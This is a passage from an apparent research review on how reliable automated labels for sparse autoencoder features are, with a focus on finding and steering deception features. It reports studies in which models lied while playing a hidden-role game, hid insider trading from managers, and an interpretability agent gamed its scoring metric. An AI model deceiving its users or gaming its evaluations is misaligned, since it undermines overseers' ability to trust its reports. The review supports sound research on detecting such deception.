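The average scores are also consistent with this. On the embedding score, the human labels were within two points of the others, so they were probably about the right subject. They fell behind only when a language model had to apply them as a rule. Human authorship alone doesn't explain the gap, because Paulo and colleagues' human labels scored about as well as their automated ones.

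The evidence for the feature explanation is how scores vary between features. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by the share of total activation that came from the most common token. When that share was at least half, each feature's best label scored 91.6% on average. When it was below a tenth, the average was 76.7%. Broad labels also scored very differently on different features. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%.

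Poorly formed features could explain why even the best scores fall as activations spread over more tokens, but not why humans scored so much lower than Delphi. Humans scored 70.0% against Delphi's 89.5% even on the most concentrated features, which should be the easiest to describe. Each group has only five features, so the exact figures could easily change, but the scorer explanation fits the human results better.

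The scores also affected how the agent worked. It could steer the model to find output-centric features but rarely did so because steering results did not raise its score. On feature 7, it reworded a label 45 times in a row for a gain of 2% and did no further investigation. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

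### One label for many features

In the tennis example, a cricket feature and a football feature could also get the label "sports", and the label would score about 98.5% for all three. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this **descriptive collision**, where several distinct features share a label.

McCann measured how often features share a label, using 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study of model circuits. Those features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features, spread over several layers and components of the two models. Researchers' notes on some of these features record differences that the label leaves out, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages".

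McCann also measured how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits. A label shared by n features leaves log₂ n bits unresolved, so "plural nouns" leaves about 6.7. The average over all 722 features is 2.85 bits, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely features.

Detection scores cannot reveal a collision because each score depends only on a label and one feature's activations, with no comparison to other features. McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same score if they activate on exactly the same test texts. The proof is trivial, and real features rarely meet this condition. The broader argument doesn't need the proof, since features that activate on different texts can each score well with the same label. McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests whether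 a label separates a feature from its closest neighbours.

The 82.1% figure comes from human labels, so it is weak evidence of how often automated labels collide. McCann expects automated labels to collide at least as often, because explainers also write short, generic phrases, but did not measure this. There are reasons to expect a lower rate. Many of the most common labels in the sample concern singular and plural forms, so the features were unusually similar to begin with. McCann also counted only identical labels, and automated labels can be long and oddly worded, so two of them may mean the same thing without matching exactly. The feature counts also need checking. The paper lists 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, 747 in total, and mentions only one duplicate.

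Several features can sometimes share a label harmlessly. For example, a model may represent plural nouns in several layers, and each of those features could deserve the label. This becomes a problem when a researcher writes that a model uses "the plural-noun feature", because the label does not identify which feature is meant or show that the others play no part.

### Good scores from untrained networks

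A label can also be accurate and score well but give no information about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

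In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern at all.

A network with random weights still turns the same word into a consistent signal that an SAE can find. One feature from an untrained Pythia model had "papers" as the active word in all of its top examples, and its label correctly described that word. A high score for the label would be deserved, but it would not show that the model had learned a concept.

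Other labels from the random networks were poor. The strongest examples for one feature all contained the letters "lat", which appeared in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. But its label was a list of common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts".

Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score for an SAE is not enough to support a claim that its features reflect something the model learned. They say explicitly that it does not show that SAEs trained on real models fail to find meaningful features. They found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

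In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE rather than the model, fixing either its feature directions or its activation patterns to random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and nearly matched them on tests of finding and editing concepts.

Random variation in the scoring does not explain these results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard benchmark's label score five times on one Gemma 2 2B SAE and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. This one could not reliably separate four similar SAE variants, and Chanin could not check it against known answers because the artificial data in which the true features are known contains no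 language to label.

### Forty features with near-chance scores

A small 2026 test on Gemma 3 27B, from the same experiment as the "Redbubble" and "e-commerce" labels for feature 62551, had the opposite problem. Its scores were so low that it was unclear what had failed. The experimenter drew 40 random features from one SAE and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each in three ways, once from the five texts that activated it most strongly and twice from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each label on 20 examples. Average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for all three methods.

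Twenty examples are too few to judge any single label. But 40 labels give 800 judgements per method, so chance is unlikely to explain an average near 50%.

The experimenter concluded that either the labelling methods or the tests were "somewhat broken" and doubted the setup. The labels came from the five texts that activated each feature most strongly, but the activating texts in the test ranked sixth to fifteenth. Lower-ranked texts often did not fit the label, as with feature 62551. The experimenter later called this split between labelling and test texts inadequate. Scoring on activating texts may also be the wrong way to test descriptions of a model's internal state about two-thirds of the way through the network, because that state may no longer closely reflect the input.

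The split is probably not the whole explanation. A feature's fifteenth-strongest text is still among its strongest, so a label that fails there may belong to a badly formed feature. The explainer also had only five examples to work from, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 40. Running the same test on a few features that activate on one known word would help separate these possibilities. If correct labels for those features also scored near 50%, the test would be at fault.

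## What does a keyword search of a feature library actually find?

A feature library has too many labels for anyone to read, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model is lying may search them for "deception". The search returns every feature whose label contains that word, including some that have nothing to do with deception, and misses relevant features with other labels. Few features in any SAE are likely to concern deception, so even a low rate of wrong labels can fill the results with false matches.

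### A search with known answers

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, 20 of which track deception. The explainer puts the word "deception" in the labels of 10 of those 20 and, wrongly, in the labels of 1 in 1,000 of the other 65,516. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the true ones for a real SAE.

A search for "deception" then returns 10 genuine features and about 66 false ones, so 13% of the results are genuine. Picking features at random would find a genuine one only about once in 3,300 tries. But a researcher who builds an experiment on one of the search results still has an 87% chance of studying the wrong feature. The same arithmetic applies to researchers who steer features with deception labels to study when models claim to have experiences, and to auditing agents that run label searches.

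In general, let N be the number of features, G the number of genuine ones, r the share of genuine features whose labels contain the search word, and e the share of all other features whose labels contain it. Then:

share of results that are genuine = rG / (rG + e(N − G))

N is thousands of times larger than G, so a small change in e has a large effect. The last column of the table shows the case where the researcher then checks every result with a test that accepts 80% of genuine features and 5% of false ones.

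| Other features wrongly labelled "deception" | Genuine results | False results | Share genuine | Share genuine after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 7 | 60% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 66 | 13% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 655 | 1.5% | 20% |

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a search on the single word "deception". Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 4% of their 50 labels were false, and at that rate 1 in 40 false labels would have to mention deception. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is more plausible if the search also accepts words such as "fake" and "trust", or if loosely true labels count as errors, such as "deception and intrigue" for a feature that responds to spy thrillers. Neuronpedia's search ranks labels by closeness in meaning, so it can return results even when the SAE has no feature for the concept.

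Testing the results removes many of the false ones, but it cannot bring back the ten genuine features that the search missed.

### Features that the search misses

A keyword search can miss a feature because its label uses a different word, or because the label describes the text before the feature activates and omits the feature's effect on the output. The SAE may also lack the feature. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses doubt that SAEs can be relied on to contain every feature in a given area, such as safety.

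A label search can overlook relevant features, and Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not rely mainly on one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content mainly by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which features activated most strongly on particular tokens. Automated labels, which they compared to a helpful "variable name", let them see at a glance what each of those features might represent.

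They used several other methods too:

- They kept only features that activated on every prompt in a set, and discarded those that also activated on "negative" prompts about something else. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.
- They looked at features whose directions lay close to that of a feature they already knew.
- They estimated each feature's effect on the choice between two possible next words.
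- For insecure code, they fitted a simple classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and looked for the features that told them apart.

In their case study of deception, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, though it cannot do this. Among the features active just before the reply, they found one that represents internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. A search for "deception" or "lying" would probably have missed this feature. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect, and a search for "honesty" would probably have found it.

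Starting from a prompt also reduces false results. Suppose 60 features in the invented SAE are active on a token. If the 66 mislabelled features are as likely to be active as the others, the expected number among those 60 is 66 × 60 / 65,536, or about 0.06. A researcher who reads only the labels of active features would rarely see a mislabelled one.

However, the most active features are not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, and the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by activation. When features were ranked by their estimated effect instead, eight of the top ten were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

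### Deception labels that stayed silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of a label search. The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. Each model received a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth. The model was secretly the Fascist Leader and would win if the other players elected it president. Two players asked it directly whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules banned lying, but nobody enforced the ban. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

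For the internal analysis they used Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with about 16,000 features per SAE. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching features were active in transcripts where a model lied.

| Feature | Label | In most transcripts with lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
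| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The four inactive features also did not activate on selected examples from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stock trader hid its insider trading from its managers.

The account of the test gives no counts, so "most" could mean 55% of transcripts or 95%. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which seems to contradict the main text unless it means only that the keyword search returned them. The test also lacks a comparison with transcripts in which the model told the truth. Without one, the activity of feature 5665 is weak evidence of lying, because the game's rules involve hidden roles and secret loyalties, and the feature might be just as active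 for an honest player.

### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of activation. The labels may be wrong, or the SAE may not have captured whatever the model does when it lies.

A third explanation is that the labels are right and the researchers expected the wrong thing from them. Explainers write labels from text that activates a feature, and in ordinary web text deception is mostly a topic, as in a novel about betrayal or a news report about a false rumour. A model's own lie may not mention deception at all. One of Gemma 2's lies in the game began "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal", which an honest Liberal could also have said. A feature that responds to stories about liars would not be expected to activate on it. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually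 lying are different things.

The game's own prompt makes this explanation harder to accept. Its subtitle describes a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", and its rules discuss at length whether players may lie. A feature for text about deception should activate there, whatever the model goes on to do. The published results do not separate the prompt from the model's reply. If feature 14971 was active on the rules and silent on the lie, it tracks text about deception and its label is fair. If it was silent throughout, its label is probably too broad or the feature has low sensitivity, the fault that Tian and colleagues measured. A list of activations token by token would answer the question cheaply. (Features 1741 and 10248 have narrower labels and could reasonably ignore a game.)

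The model may also not represent its answer as deception. The prompt told it to play "ruthlessly to win" and that winning was its only concern, so it may have represented a false claim about its team as something closer to a move in a game. The paper acknowledges that this instruction rules out conclusions about spontaneous lying.

### More than 100 features on a dial

Next, the researchers tried to stop the lying by steering. They used a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that let them set each feature of an SAE on Llama 3.3 70B anywhere from −1 (suppressed) to +1 (maximised). To keep politics out of the results, they replaced the game's Liberals and Fascists with snails and slugs.

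The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. No feature that the search had returned for deception stopped the lie when turned all the way down. The feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" made no difference at its highest or lowest setting. By contrast, adjusting a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

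They noted three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but the replies became much less coherent.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.
- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

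The third exception is the biggest problem for a label search, because the feature that produced a confession has a label about grammar and a search for "deception" would miss it. The feature may have worked by pushing the model towards the style of a public statement, so it is not necessarily a feature for honesty.

The paper's summary says that steering more than 100 deception-related features failed to prevent lying. According to an appendix, the researchers picked these features by hand, and some had labels about identity or reporting. The number of failed features with deception labels is therefore smaller than the total, and the paper does not state it. Steering many of the identity features made the model repeat fragments such as "I am" and "Who is", which shows that the intervention was strong enough to disrupt the model but not that it had anything to do with lying.

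Keeping a model from talking about bananas is simpler than changing its decision about what to claim, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. That decision might depend on many features, and steering one at a time would leave the others in place. The result does show that a deception label is a poor guide to which feature to steer to stop a model from lying.

The study was small, with 2 to 30 trials per model. The researchers had no budget for computing and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They call the findings preliminary. The failures of the deception labels fit what is known about label errors in general, but we cannot tell from this study what share of such labels would fail a better test.

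They also tried choosing features without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found the trade but did not make it, or refused. Then they ranked features by the difference in average activation between the responses that traded and those that refused. Among the top features in the smaller of their two SAEs were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". A search for "deception" would have returned none of them. The labels also suggest that these features may rank highly simply because placing a trade involves quantities and orders, while refusing one does not. The features separated the two groups on a plot, but the researchers did not test whether the features could predict anything on new prompts.

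### A keyword list with a classifier behind it

Cundy and Gleave (2025) used label search in a way that depends much less on the labels. Their paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, is about what happens when developers use a lie detector during a model's training. Their main detector reads a model's raw activations, but in an appendix they built another from SAE features with published labels.

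They kept the 1,598 features whose labels matched a list of more than 90 keywords. For each feature, they recorded the highest, lowest and average activation over a response. Then they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Each z is a recorded activation value, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets each weight w using responses already marked as truthful or deceptive.

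The keyword list is very broad. It includes obvious words such as "Deceive", "Fraud" and "Mislead", but also "Truth", "Honest", "Loyal", "Evidence", "Proof", "Valid", "Witness" and "Trust". The appendix does not explain how the software matched keywords to labels. Stems such as "Decept", "Integrit" and "Perjur" only make sense if the software matched parts of words, in which case some keywords would match labels unrelated to honesty. The labels in this table are invented examples.

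| Keyword | Probable target | Labels it could also match |
|---|---|---|
| lying | Telling lies | "Underlying causes", "applying a rule" |
| Fib | Small lies | "Fibonacci numbers" |
| Forge | Forgery | "Forgetting names" |
| Oath | Sworn statements | "Expressions of loathing" |
| Verac | Veracity | "Veracruz and other Mexican cities" |
| Valid | Valid claims | "Validation of web forms" |
| False | False statements | "True and False values in code" |

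The number of false matches would depend on how the software matches text. If the search were case-sensitive, "lying" would still match "Underlying", but "Oath" would no longer match "loathing". Whole-word matches can also be false, because a label about trust funds matches "Trust" under any rule.

False matches do little harm here because the labels affect only which features go into the classifier, and training on the marked examples sets their weights. A feature for Fibonacci numbers that got onto the list would be inactive on nearly all responses, truthful or deceptive, so training would give it a tiny weight at most. A feature labelled "honest" that was more active on lies would get a positive weight and count as evidence of deception.

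Training the classifier requires examples that someone has marked as truthful or deceptive, and Cundy and Gleave used 3,250 of them. The classifier cannot give weight to a feature that the keyword list left out. It may also give a feature a large weight because of an accidental pattern in the examples, so a large weight does not confirm that the feature's label is correct.

The feature-based detector worked, but not as well as the simpler one that read raw activations. Cundy and Gleave measured both by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The feature-based detector scored 0.903 and the raw-activation detector scored 0.993, so the first put about 10 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order and the second fewer than 1. They had expected that features chosen for their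 relevance might help when examples were scarce, but the raw-activation detector still did clearly better with only 300 examples.

The score of 0.903 doesn't show that the labels were good, because the detector was compared with raw activations but not with 1,598 features picked at random. If random features scored about as well, the keyword list would have added nothing. The 0.09 gap between the two detectors doesn't show that the labels were bad either, because the SAE loses some information when it converts activations into features, and the detectors summarised each response differently.

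The examples also differ from the lies in the game. GPT-4o and other large models wrote both the truthful and the deceptive responses, and the detector read the activations of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed them. The detector learned to recognise responses that contradict the facts in the prompt, and a model may represent such a contradiction without intending to deceive anyone.

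### "Secret" features in prompts about secrets

More recently, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, combined prompts, labels and steering to look for deception features in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They wrote 100 prompts that gave the model a secret word and said in various ways that it had to stay hidden. The user then asked for the word, and a reply counted as deceptive if the model withheld it.

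The researchers made an attribution graph for each prompt. Starting at words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt, they followed the connections towards the answer and noted features linked to concealment, secrecy or negation. They then multiplied a feature's activation by five and either added the result to the original or subtracted it. If this changed the model's reply from keeping the word secret to revealing it, or the reverse, they listed the feature as a "deception feature".

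The list has 112 entries. The label is simply "secret" in 29 of them, and 53 contain "secret" or "secrecy". Only two mention deception, "concealment and deception" and "deception and perception". Others include "Access and permissions", "reveal" and "inaugural, unveiled". The paper calls the 112 features unique, but three appear more than once, usually under slightly different labels, which leaves 108. Feature 95840 in layer 8, for example, appears as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

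Most of these labels may well be accurate, since the prompts say that a word is secret or hidden and features for those words are active. Calling them deception features is doubtful. Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information on a user's explicit instructions, so a model that keeps a password secret because it was told to counts as deceptive. In ordinary usage, deception means causing someone to believe something false. A reader who sees only the phrase "deception features" would not know that the model never had to lie.

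Their main result fits a simpler explanation, that the features carry the instruction to keep the word hidden. When they pushed down the ten most frequent features, every reply that had kept the secret gave it away. Pushing down features that carry the instruction would weaken it, and the model would then answer the question. Pushing the features up made 21% of the open replies secretive, as expected, but it also made 50% of the secretive replies reveal the word. Features that promote secrecy should not do that, so some of the flips probably came from the strong push disrupting the model.

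Lim and colleagues compared the top ten features with 100 random control groups of ten, but drew those groups from the rest of their list, where every feature had already flipped at least one reply. The comparison shows that the most common features on the list have a stronger effect than the others. It does not show that features with labels about secrecy matter more than other active features, because it included no group without such labels. Lim and colleagues also do not report how many candidates failed the steering test, so a reader cannot tell whether passing it was difficult.

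Lim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature and that their selection may contain human bias. Two changes to the experiment would address much of the problem. The first is to draw control groups from all the features active on the prompts and steer them equally strongly. The second is to use prompts that give the model a reason to lie without using words such as "hidden", "secret" or "private", and check whether the same features are active when it lies.

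## Does a label predict what steering the feature does?

A feature's label often does not predict what steering the feature does. A label written from activating texts describes what the model was reading when the feature was active, while steering changes what the model writes next. In a 2025 benchmark, features that researchers picked by their labels steered a model about a quarter as well as an ordinary fine-tuning method. Later papers narrowed the gap by choosing features differently, although changes in the test account for part of the gain. A mismatch does the most harm when researchers use the label to explain a steering result, as one 2025 paper did to argue that language models may be role-playing when they deny being conscious.

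### Why reading and writing can differ

The direction dᵢ that steering adds is not the one that determines when a feature activates. For that, the SAE stores a second direction, eᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = σ(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The explainer's example texts show when a feature is active, so they are evidence about its encoder vector. Steering adds the feature's decoder vector, and the effect depends on what the later layers do with it. Nothing in the SAE's training requires a feature that activates on a topic to make the model write about that topic.

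Steering also puts the feature in conditions that no example text shows. Researchers often add the direction at every token, even where the feature would be inactive, and at several times its natural strength. Subtracting the direction can create conditions even further from those in ordinary text, because a feature's strength is never negative without steering.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 (layer 8, feature 9508) that activates on the word "primary" and directly promotes forms of the same word. An explainer could easily label it "primary". When Arad and colleagues steered the feature while the model continued the phrase "She saw a", weak steering changed nothing, medium steering produced a sentence about a teacher, and strong steering produced the word "school" over and over. The model wrote as if the last word it had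 read was "primary". The label would be correct, but a researcher who expected the steered model to say "primary" would mostly be wrong.

Some other features behave the same way. One whose top promoted token is "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "missions" made it write "statement". By contrast, feature 8827 in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair", and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. None of the hair tokens it promotes were among the tokens that activate it most strongly.

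Arad and colleagues turned this difference into two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's strongest activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it most promotes. The output score measures whether steering makes those promoted tokens more likely. The model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," once with the feature pushed up strongly and once without:

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/V)·p

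In this formula, p is the probability of the highest-ranked promoted token, r is its rank among all the model's predictions, and V is the vocabulary size.

They scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. Labels based on activating texts are therefore a poor guide to steering for many features, including some that they describe accurately.

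A feature with a low output score may still have an effect, because it could change the answer through later layers without making its promoted tokens more likely.

### AxBench, where the label is also the target

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, 500 for each of four layers, and steered the feature that each label belonged to. A language model then judged the replies from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the reply included the concept (c), whether it was relevant to the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

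score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any point makes the whole score zero, so a reply full of the concept that ignores the question earns nothing.

The rival methods started from the wording of the label. The fine-tuning methods trained on 72 replies containing the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini. For prompting, a language model turned the concept into an instruction. A wrong label didn't lower these methods' scores, because they were built to produce whatever concept the label named and the judge checked for the same concept. It did lower the SAE feature's score, because the feature was already fixed. The SAE score therefore depends on both whether the label is right and whether the feature can steer.

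Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. SAE features scored 0.165. ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced that learns one direction for each concept, scored 0.543. Adding a single direction can evidently work if that direction was trained to fit the concept.

They attributed at least part of the SAE result to the labels, which they said tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A second test in the same paper complicates that explanation. For each concept, they ignored the label and searched the SAE for the feature that best separated training replies with the concept from replies without it. On new texts, the area under the ROC curve for detecting the concept rose from 0.695 for the features chosen by label to 0.917 for the replacements, but the steering score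 fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Features that fitted the concept better did not steer better. This suggests that the main problem was the difference between detecting a concept and producing it in the model's output, rather than wrong labels. The evidence is not conclusive, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same detection test, so some of the replacement features may have picked up quirks of the generated text instead of the concept.

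### What selection by output recovered

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on 1,000 of AxBench's concept-feature pairs, from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They then removed the features with low output scores. The table gives the average overall scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature with the matching label, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept, AxBench | 0.186 | 0.143 |
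| SAE feature with the matching label, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Same, output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Same, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues credit the filter with a two- to threefold improvement in their summary. That figure compares the filtered features with AxBench's results, but the scores had already risen in the rerun, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rise came from drawing different instructions or from unstable judging. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used an OpenAI model. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

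The original gap between SAE features and LoRA was 0.411 at layer 20 and 0.440 at layer 31. The rerun alone closed about 25% of the gap at layer 20 and 56% at layer 31. The strictest filter closed a further 62% and 19% of the original gap, leaving 14% and 25%. Better selection therefore closed more of the gap than the rerun did at layer 20, but less at layer 31.

Even these shares probably overstate how well the filter works. Arad and colleagues took LoRA's scores from AxBench without rerunning it, and if their judge was more generous than AxBench's, LoRA would have scored higher too. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed, while LoRA's average covers every concept. In a separate test on random features, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them, and 0.1 is stricter. A researcher whose concept belongs to a discarded feature learns only that steering with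 it will probably fail.

### Labels from people's tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well as the features. Their labels came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". The method has four steps:

1. Run Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features over the posts of one forum.
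2. For each feature, measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and predict a tag when that share passes a threshold.
3. Score how well each feature's predictions match each tag.
4. Discard rare tags and features with output scores below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The score in the third step is a version of F1, a standard measure of how well predictions match known answers:

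match = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

TP counts posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP counts false alarms, and FN counts misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, a tag on 1% of posts has a w of about 10, so a false alarm is weighted about ten times as heavily as a miss. The usual detection score gives a much smaller penalty for a broad label like "sports" on a feature for tennis scores.

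Jørgensen and Hansen tested 11 forums at layers 17 and 32. They had tuned their settings on seven of the forums at layer 32 only, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test. On several forums, steering scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting still did better. They report the results only in charts, so readers can't calculate the share of the gap as precisely as they can for Arad and colleagues.

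The comparison with LoRA is again uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on Neuronpedia's, which they think may be because simpler labels are easier for the model to understand. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The method also kept only 50 pairs from each forum, out of some 131,000 features. It therefore shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well towards a known topic, not that a typical feature does what its label suggests. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

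Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their method had picked and compared those features with random ones. The picked features steered better, even without the output score, so some of the gain came from choosing better features rather than from relabeling them. The new labels probably helped too, because they nearly closed the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label.

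Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that removing the output score made only a modest difference. They used a threshold of 0.001, and at that threshold Arad and colleagues, whose whole method is the output score, also saw modest gains, of 0.08 at one layer and 0.03 at the other. Their large gain came at a threshold of 0.1, and only at layer 20.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of steering with the few features whose activations most closely track a behaviour was not the best choice across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions were close to the one learned by a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour, steered about equally well. An SAE may split one concept into several narrow features, and the paper suggests including these in the selection. A label search that returns only one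 of them would find only part of what the model uses.

### Side effects of a strong push

A label names a topic, so it doesn't predict what else steering the feature will change. In AxBench, replies became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength increased, whatever the method. In the earlier layers, even the concept rating eventually fell. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

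The examples in *Steering LLMs?* show several kinds of damage. Turning up the "China" feature made the model answer a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Turning up the "alcohol" feature made it advise the user to drink responsibly after correctly translating "good evening" into French. The "spain" feature made it write a code comment in Spanish. These effects make sense in hindsight, but a reader who knew only the label could not have predicted whether steering would change the topic, add a safety warning or change the language.

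Steering can also show that a label is too broad. With the "training" feature turned up, the model was asked to draw a house in text characters and built it out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. The judge rated the concept of training as absent. Jørgensen and Hansen list this as a mistake by the judge, but the feature could also represent muscle growth, which "training" describes only loosely.

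Anthropic studied the problem in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) by turning features up and down to change a model's social biases. Arad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a feature's activations can differ from its causal effect, and that choosing features by their activations makes steering less reliable. Wu and colleagues cite its finding that strong steering harms a model's abilities.

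### Deception features and claims of consciousness

A wrong label lowers a method's score in the benchmarks, but it could reverse the conclusion of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025).

The three researchers, from AE Studio, first prompted models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then usually described having a subjective experience. To find out whether such claims were a performance, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and features available through Goodfire, an interpretability company. They gave the model the same kind of prompt, steered it with those features, and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?"

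They tested six features one at a time. Then they ran 50 trials per condition, each time picking two to four deception-related features at random and steering them all down or all up. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features steered down and in 16% with them steered up. Chance cannot explain a difference that large over 50 trials per condition. But these figures compare steering in opposite directions, so they do not show how far each direction moved the model from its normal behaviour.

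In the main text, Berg and colleagues say only that they "identified" features related to deception and role-play. They do not describe a search procedure there, give the number of candidates, or report any check of the texts that activate the features. The paper identifies the features by their labels, which include "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

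Their argument has four steps:

1. Pushing these directions down makes the model claim consciousness more often, and pushing them up makes it do so less often.
2. The directions control deception and role-play.
3. Pushing them down therefore makes the model more honest, or less inclined to perform.
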